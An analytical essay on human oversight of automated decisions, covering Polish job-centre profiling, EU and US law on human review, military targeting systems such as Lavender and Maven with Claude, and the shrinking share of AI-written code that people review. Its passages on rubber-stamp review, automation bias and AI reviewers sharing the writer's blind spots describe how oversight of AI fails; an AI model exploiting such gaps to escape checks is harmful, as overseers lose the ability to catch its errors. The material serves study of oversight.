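Counsellors changed the recommended profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to a 2015 ministry document cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. That figure describes the scheme's early period. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur cite later research that puts corrections "below 4 per cent".

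Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. These counsellors knew how to do it and had been willing to, so the low rate is harder to explain by ignorance or blind trust in computers.

Counsellors could accept the recommendation without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the researcher Jędrzej Niklas reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, though he thinks the main problem was that they lacked the time to consider cases in detail.

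In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. One office that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, which adds up to roughly an eight-hour day. Nationally, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the mental weaknesses that lead people to over-rely on machines. She identifies four other influences on Polish staff: policy, the organisation they worked in, their professionalism and the technology itself. Chiodo and colleagues include similar causes in their five groups of ways human review can fail. Only one group concerns the reviewer's own failings, such as tiredness or automation bias. The others are faults in the machine,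 faults in the workflow, faults in the interface between person and machine, and outside pressures such as unreasonable workplace demands. The Polish evidence points mainly to workflow and pressure, which an employer can change.

The override rate also understates counsellors' influence, because they could steer the result through the answers they entered. One question, about what made it hard for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and poor "job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. Staff also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

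So counsellors had more authority than the figure of 0.58 per cent suggests, but nobody could check how they used it. The ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire from applicants to prevent cheating, so applicants could not see or correct the answers the counsellor ticked. One person whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know there were three profiles until the researcher mentioned them.

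### How the scheme ended

The ministry refused to publish the formula until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the scheme ineffective and warned that it could discriminate, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to fall into profile III. In an official evaluation that Niklas cites, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

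Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting that the government had decided by regulation what personal data the software could use, and that the unemployed had no adequate way to appeal against their profile. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the judges unanimously accepted the complaint about data, ruling that Parliament should have set those rules in a statute and that the provision would lapse after twelve months. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon (2016) had also called for a separate appeal, but the judges found nothing unconstitutional in the lack of one. Profiling ended in June 2019. According to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, it had become a routine procedure.

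### Whether review makes decisions more accurate

Counsellors would probably have overridden the automated profiles more often if they had had more time and less fear of their supervisors. We can't tell whether this would have made the results more accurate, because nobody had established anyone's correct profile. The effect of overrides on accuracy is easier to study in a benefit office, where rules determine who is entitled to what.

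Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and an official reviews them all. She catches 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly overturns 1 per cent of its correct decisions. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the value of her review depends on the software's accuracy.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she fixes | Correct decisions she spoils | Errors after review |
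|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 2.44% | 24.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 24.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

When the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, she reduces the number of errors by about a fifth. When it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she increases the number by more than half, even though she is just as good at her job, because there are fewer errors for her to find and more correct decisions for her to wrongly overturn.

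In general, if the machine's error rate is p, she catches a share c of its errors and she overturns a share w of its correct decisions, her review reduces errors only if

c·p > w·(1 − p)

which is the same as p > w/(c + w). With c at 0.4 and w at 0.01, the break-even point is 0.01/0.41, or about 2.44 per cent. To be useful when the machine errs 1 per cent of the time, she would have to overturn no more than 4 of the 990 correct decisions.

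An office could still want her review if the errors she fixes are worse than the ones she makes. A wrongful refusal may leave a man homeless, while a wrongful payment costs the office some money. At a 1 per cent error rate, her review would be worthwhile if the average error she fixed did about two and a half times as much harm as the average one she introduced. The office could also let her reverse only refusals, so that her mistakes would never leave anyone destitute. It is harder to predict how c will change as software improves, because the remaining errors may be strange ones that anyone would spot or subtle ones that hardly anyone would.

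Evidence on human review is mostly discouraging. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) concludes that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

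*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, was the largest test of human–AI combinations at the time. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, and the losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. These results are roughly what we would expect from the table.

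Those experiments used older systems, and their participants had no caseload or supervisor. Sztandar-Sztanderska's more recent work suggests that real offices add obstacles, some of which money could remove. But better staffing only raises c and lowers w, and the software is improving too. If the software eventually makes very few errors, an office will find it hard to justify reviewing every decision for accuracy. It will have to argue instead that review keeps someone answerable or protects the agency of the people affected.

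### What European law requires

The first of the European Union's two main rules on the subject is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

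The word "solely" weakens Article 22. Green found it or similar wording in 20 of the 41 policies he surveyed, and he points out that, read literally, such a rule doesn't apply if a human is even nominally involved. A claimant refused by software alone may have a right to contest the decision under Article 22, but may lose that right if the office adds an official who approves every refusal without reading it.

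The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the score had been calculated, but SCHUFA claimed trade secrecy and argued that it only supplied information, while the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the bank would be responsible, even though only the agency could explain the score.

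In effect, the court looked at who really made the decision rather than who had the formal authority to make it. By the same reasoning, a Polish counsellor who accepted more than 99 per cent of recommendations was drawing strongly on them, and the software was making the decisions. This is only an analogy, because SCHUFA was a company passing its score to another company, and the court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. Polish law could also have authorised the scheme under one of the exceptions, provided it included suitable safeguards.

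Green cites guidance from European and British regulators that treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. A low override rate is a sensible warning sign, but the rate would make a bad target. If software makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and the office expects its officials to override 50, at least 40 of those overrides must be wrong.

The other European rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and those that employers use to hire or dismiss people. The Act divides the work of oversight among three parties:

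- **The provider**, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It has to build in the means of oversight or tell the user which measures to put in place.
- **The deployer**, such as a job centre, must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty comes from Article 26.
- **The overseer** must be in a position to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, or stop the system.

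Article 14 requires much more than a human somewhere in the process. The Polish counsellor could reverse a result, but she had little support and could barely have assessed the system's limits in five minutes. But the Act doesn't set a minimum review time or the share of errors an overseer must catch. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that the Act presumes almost superhuman abilities in people who may end up approving results automatically. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) likewise finds that both laws address the quality of oversight too little.

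Nobody will be able to see how Article 14 works for some time. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Human review in American state law

American rules vary much more, because most come from the states and usually cover one sector at a time. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, groups the laws and bills by how much they require of the human. The weakest, such as Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice decisions, require only some human involvement. Others would let workers reject or change what the software proposes. A California bill, SB 947, would require an employer's reviewer to gather her own evidence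 about a worker before a decision such as a dismissal. Some laws keep AI out of a task altogether, as Texas did in 2025 when it prohibited the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. As with Article 22, the ban's effect will depend heavily on what counts as "alone", since a manager could sign whatever the software proposes. Khan warns that under the weaker rules even a cursory review can become an escape clause.

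### Oversight as an excuse

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can be worse than having no such rules. When officials and the public worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, a legislature requires a human reviewer, and everyone feels safer about adopting the algorithm. If the reviewer can't correct it, the rule has helped a bad system get adopted.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because judges have no reason to consult a score that may not change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so. Austria's employment service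 used a similar defence, praising its algorithm as objective and precise but calling it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

He supports the argument with cases like these but does not compare governments with and without oversight rules, so we can't tell how many of these systems would have gone ahead without the rules. But his argument fits Poland quite well. The ministry there could point to the counsellor's final say, though it gave her only a few minutes to use it.

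Oversight also affects who gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operators who absorb it to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies that had produced the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called their investigation "sloppy". The force disciplined the detective and his commander. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The officers were careless, but the people who gave them the system should have shared the blame.

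AB 2575, a California bill that Khan describes, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. An injured patient would still need someone else to hold responsible, presumably the hospital or the software company.

Green would shift the main burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Green would rule out some uses entirely. For the rest, he asks how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needed little discretion and the algorithm was trustworthy, the agency could leave the decision mainly to the algorithm. If the decision needed a lot of discretion and the algorithm was untrustworthy,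 people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

### Someone to appeal to

Green's proposal would keep some bad systems out of use, but even a good system will sometimes wrongly refuse someone. The best argument for human review is that it gives that person someone to appeal to. The man who missed his interview because he was in hospital needs an official who will read his letter and can reverse the refusal. This matters more to him than whether her reviews make the office's decisions more accurate on average.

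Appeals can also improve accuracy when reviewing every decision does not. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims, 10 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 5 of the people it wrongly refused and 20 of those it rightly refused. The official now reviews 25 files, 20 per cent of which contain an error, far above the break-even point of 2.44 per cent. With the same skill as before, she fixes 2 errors and wrongly overturns 0.2 correct decisions on average. Claimants also bring evidence that the software lacked or ignored. If this evidence let her catch 80 per cent of the errors, she would fix 4, as many as she fixed by reviewing all 1,000 files.

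The other five people get nothing from this arrangement. Green objects to relying on human intervention after the fact because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know their rights or can't afford to wait. This is a serious objection to using appeals as the only protection. An office can answer part of it by giving reasons with every refusal, making appeals easy and continuing payments until it has heard them. It could also have officials check a random sample of refusals to estimate how many mistakes go uncontested.

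Poland shows that having a human in the loop is different from having someone to appeal to. Every applicant met the counsellor who approved the profile, but many could not have argued with her because they didn't know what she was deciding. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't settle this either, because the overseer it describes works for the deployer and it gives the person affected no right to speak to her. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, which would at least help them know what to contest.

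Appeals also deal with one person at a time. A successful appeal in Poland might have moved a single mother from profile III to profile II, but it would not have created another training place or changed the ministry's target for how many people belonged in each profile. The ministry had set that target as part of a collective decision about whom to help, and had not told parliament. Counsellors could not have reversed that decision by overriding unfair results. It became known because campaigners went to court to get the formula and researchers persuaded the ministry to release its internal reports.

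## Human judgement in military targeting

Someone wrongly refused a benefit can appeal afterwards, but human judgement can protect a person from a mistaken air strike only if it comes before the strike. This is partly why the phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate about weapons. When the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase, the British government was promising that its weapons would always be under human control, without explaining what the human would do. An operator who switched on a weapon and left it to find targets for a week would control it in some sense. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to exclude such cases, and asked for human control over each individual attack.

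A state that uses force decides whether to fight, whom to treat as an enemy and how many civilian deaths to accept for a given military gain. These are collective decisions, even if a government makes them in secret. Officers then apply them to particular people and buildings.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described the main legal rules for officers in a response to the *Guardian*. The target must be lawful, such as a member of an organised armed group or someone taking a direct part in the fighting. The commander must judge whether the civilian harm he expects is excessive relative to the military advantage, and try to reduce that harm, for example by his choice of weapon. The legality of his judgement depends on the information he had before the strike, not on the result. Software can help him estimate how many people are in a building, but it cannot determine whether their deaths would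 be "excessive", because that depends on how much weight someone gives to their lives.

### From surveillance to strike

Suppose an air force is looking for hidden missiles and suspects they are in a warehouse at the edge of a town. American officers would probably use the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven included Claude, an AI model from Anthropic.

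The process begins with collecting intelligence. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and more than 150 other feeds, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. The next step is to nominate the warehouse as a possible target, which analysts used to do. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting, describes Maven and Claude generating hundreds of possible targets, giving their coordinates and ranking them by importance.

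Next, analysts review the nomination to establish what the warehouse holds, who lives nearby and what a strike would do to them. Software now contributes to this review too. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports, citing the Guardian, that Maven recommends a weapon, taking account of stocks and past performance, and evaluates the legal grounds for the strike.

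The file then goes to an officer for approval. She may see a location, a rank, a recommended weapon and a legal assessment, all of which are conclusions. To check them, she would have to open the images and messages they are based on and find out how old that material is. If she approves the strike, a crew carries it out and Maven analyses the damage.

A person who chooses targets from a list made by software is a human in the loop, though the software has already narrowed her choice. She can refuse any target on the list, but she can't easily tell what the software left off it or which doubts it discounted. Researchers call this kind of software a decision-support system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares it with weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

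### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers described a system of that name that scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The officers said that in earlier wars the army had bombed people at home only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long check of each one. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, which meant tens of thousands of people, far too many for analysts to investigate one by one.

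About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then told officers to treat Lavender's results more or less as orders, at least for junior militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve them all in about 26 eight-hour days.

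The check worked because Hamas's military wing had no women, so a woman on the list was probably an error. But even a conscientious reviewer could not use it to identify a man whom the system had marked by mistake, perhaps because he had received a militant's old phone.

Checking a sample of 400 names is a reasonable way to estimate the error rate, probably to within about 3 percentage points. But it doesn't identify the wrong names in the rest of the list, and the estimate holds only for the cut-off score the army was using at the time. One officer said that when targets ran short, the army attacked people at a lower cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would be expected to include more people who were not militants, and the officer recalled the system flagging police and civil defence workers.

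If the officers are right, people higher up still controlled the campaign. They chose the cut-off, decided to bomb men at home with their families and, according to two of the officers, ruled that killing up to 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable for each junior militant. The man who had 20 seconds for each name had formal authority over it, but these earlier decisions had settled nearly everything.

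The IDF rejects this account. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is a militant, and says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Its denial that it uses AI to identify militants is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He also insisted that people made the decisions.

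The lecture does not show how long those people took, and the 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims without access to the systems. The two accounts of review conflict less than they seem to, because an army's directives can require an independent examination while its officers, under pressure for more targets, carry out a much quicker check.

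### Maven in the Iran war

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. It reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had helped shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

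These figures are weaker evidence about human review than they appear to be. Planners were using Maven to draw up targets before the war, so officers may have had days or weeks to study some of the targets they struck on the first day. Cooper also did not say that officers approved strikes in seconds. He could have been describing the time it takes to combine reports or locate a building.

The worst known mistake of the campaign was a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, which reportedly killed at least 165 people, most of them young girls. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found an American missile had probably hit the school. Sources familiar with the findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had been separate from the neighbouring military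 site since about 2017, and public satellite images showed bright murals on its walls.

These findings do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, but they do show that a reviewer would have needed recent evidence of what was at the site. Exact coordinates can look reliable even when they are years out of date, and an officer could not detect this by studying the coordinates alone. A few minutes with a recent photograph might have been enough to reveal the error.

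### What shorter decision times do

Faster software can give an officer more time to consider a strike, but her commander may use the time saved to send her more targets. Suppose missiles will stay in a warehouse for another hour. If analysts take 50 minutes to find them, she has 10 minutes to decide whether to strike. If software finds them in 5 minutes, she has 55. If she has to consider 11 targets in those 55 minutes, she has 5 minutes for each, half of what she had when analysts did the search.

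Faster threat warnings for aircraft are an example of the more benign kind. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force special operations, credited AI with cutting the time it took to deliver them from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, the Washington Institute reports. That protects crews and gives them more time to react. If the officers' testimony is accurate, Lavender is an example of the other kind, because their commanders kept demanding more targets and any time the machine saved went into producing them.

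The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* argues that real-time control is doubtful when a targeting process shrinks to minutes or seconds, and that automation bias is a second problem. It cites an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Steering away takes far less thought than judging whether a strike is lawful, so the result gives some reason to doubt that a person who can step in will do so. It does not show how an officer's accuracy changes as the time to decide falls from an hour to a minute.

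Speed can also lead people to neglect questions that the software wasn't asked to answer. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), said that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused striking more targets with winning the war. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

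### American policy and the UN talks

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including certain human-supervised defences against sudden attacks on ships and bases.

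This flexibility makes sense because a ship under attack from a dozen missiles has no time for someone to approve each interception, and its defences are aimed at missiles, not people. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so the department can decide that very little judgement is appropriate for a particular weapon. It can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

Many governments want an international treaty instead. They have discussed one for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the convention's Review Conference that November was the obvious occasion to start negotiating.

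The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, and that delegates finished after four in the morning. They agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Some observers want to try a process outside the convention, which would avoid a veto but might leave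 out the countries that make the weapons.

Even a strong treaty might not have covered Lavender or Maven. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, while officers using those two systems approved the strikes themselves. A rule against autonomous weapons could therefore still allow an officer to approve a strike in 20 seconds, unless it also specified what the officer must know and how much time they must have to decide.

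### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same gap appeared in the dispute between Anthropic and the US government. While negotiating a $200 million contract, Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use it for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not constrain military action, and worried that Claude might fail to perform a lawful task when commanders needed it.

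In February 2026, hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. The military kept using Anthropic's model, Claude, in Iran. According to the Washington Post's sources, commanders relied on it so heavily that the government would have used its legal powers to keep access if Anthropic had tried to cut it off.

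Anthropic sued in two courts and, by late September, had won in one and lost in the other:

| Date (2026) | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal court in California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation. |
| August | The same court | Lin rules the designation "illegal and baseless". |
| September | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Judges uphold a separate designation by two votes to one. |

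The courts applied different laws. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law in the California case focuses on hostile or malicious conduct, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a system. The appeals court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the designation depended on the company's conduct rather than its motives. The dissenting judge thought her colleagues had interpreted "manipulate" too broadly.

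As a result, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid its contractors to use it in defence work, though other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's products. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company was considering further legal action.

Neither court decided whether the military should have autonomous weapons or who should set limits on them. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On that view, a company may refuse to sell its product for a particular use, but it can't stop the government from buying a different product.

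Anthropic is well placed to judge how reliable its own model is, but it has no such advantage in judging how much surveillance a country should accept, and nobody elected it to do so. Its limits bind only its own products, and it could drop them. The executive has a better claim to speak for voters, but "any lawful purpose" rules out only what the law already prohibits, and much of the restriction on autonomous weapons comes from a directive that the Pentagon wrote for itself.

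A legislature could set a limit that binds both the company and the Pentagon, and would have to debate it in public. Legislators would need to know what the military was doing to enforce that limit. After the Minab strike, more than 45 Democratic senators had to write to Hegseth to ask for an explanation. A law would work better if it also required the military to record who reviewed each target and for how long, and let a committee inspect the records.

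The limit would also have to cover the right part of the targeting process. Anthropic objected to weapons that act without a person, but Claude was already helping to rank targets for people to approve. If those people approve whatever they are shown, the limit preserves little more than their formal authority.

### Sparing civilians and deciding to kill

The case for faster and more accurate systems is that they could save lives. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry. One of the Israeli officers said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If software identifies targets better than people do, insisting on human judgement could cause civilian deaths that relying on the software would have prevented.

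Israel claims that the Gospel, a system that marks buildings, helped it reduce civilian casualties, but OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) notes that critics call the system unproven at best. RUSI's analysis concludes that Israel has used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined Maven's early use in Somalia, which began in December 2017, and found more civilian harm and no evidence that AI had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the increase, since Washington had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year. A fair test would compare similar strikes with and without the software, but the military keeps much of the necessary information secret.

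Better identification of targets may save fewer people than one would expect. Suppose an army bombs 100 men in their homes, 10 of whom are not militants, and each strike also kills four other people. The total is 500 deaths. Software that prevented half of the mistaken strikes would reduce it to 475. Waiting until the men had left home could spare up to 400 people without any improvement in the software. If a system halved the deaths per strike but led the army to carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by half.

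Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons would want a person to decide even if a machine made fewer mistakes. One reason is that someone has to answer for the death, which the tracing condition is meant to ensure. Another is that a human life deserves another person's consideration before anyone ends it. Casualty figures cannot refute this second argument, because it concerns how people die. Human approval as the Israeli officers described it would not satisfy the argument either, because an officer who listens for a male voice and then approves the strike has hardly considered the man's life.

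A common objection is that war has never met this standard, since a gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it. By this argument, much ordinary warfare would also be wrong, unless the argument applies more narrowly, perhaps to systems that single out particular people. Unlike the soldiers in the trench, who are killed because of where they are, a man on Lavender's list is killed because of a judgement about who he is, which a person could have examined and found to be wrong.

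The Red Cross makes a similar distinction in the rules it wants. It would ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict the rest. A ship's defences could still shoot down missiles without an officer's approval. But a human would have to make any decision to attack a person, even if the army's software had a better record than people do.

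## People who supervise AI agents in software and AI research

In some software companies, AI now writes so much code that many changes take effect without anyone reading them. Programmers have long reviewed each other's work. One proposes a change, called a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it, comments if necessary and approves it before it joins the product. The colleague is a human in the loop, and the company's systems record what she does. Increasingly, the proposals come from *AI agents*, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault, with little direction. The review records therefore provide unusually good evidence of what happens to human review when machines produce most of the work.

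### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 changes by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of changes they merged into the product each month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of all changes as written by AI. AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for whatever affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46.

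For the reviewers, the cause of the increase hardly mattered. The company's total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Converting the percentages into numbers shows where the growth went. For every 100 changes before the target, there were roughly this many afterwards:

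| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The reviewers resemble the benefit official who, on the day 240 files arrived, studied as many as ever and signed the rest. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, just as a low override rate can. Still, the median reviewer was giving about twice as many approvals without comment, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

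The company's quality measures barely changed. The share of changes that were merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, though the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures do not capture defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain.

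The AI reviewer may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. There may also be faults nobody has found, since a team can only revert a change after someone notices a problem. Review also spread knowledge of the code among the people responsible for it, which reverts don't measure. Even if the code is as good as before, a company whose engineers have not read a third of the recent changes may struggle to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone to understand what the system can do.

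Public software projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when the study weighted each contributor equally, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

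People seem to take longer to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds when the code was AI-written. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 13 per cent used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Its interviews suggest that developers turned to AI because they had too much to review, but nothing in its survey indicates that AI solved the problem.

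### What people still decide at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that build AI have handed more of their programming to it than most of their customers have. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The figure does not show how closely engineers directed or checked that work. An engineer may have specified a change exactly and read every line, or asked for a feature in one sentence and approved whatever came back.

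Human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article mentions Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, review is a fifth of the work. If Claude cuts the writing to half an hour, review is four-fifths of the remaining two and a half hours, and going much faster would mean cutting the review.

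HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed changes. A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose 5 per cent of changes contain a fault and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faults it can recognise. If it can recognise every fault, 1 per cent of changes still contain one after review. If it shares the writer's blind spots and can't recognise half the faults, 3 per cent do. Human reviewers have blind spots too, but probably different ones.

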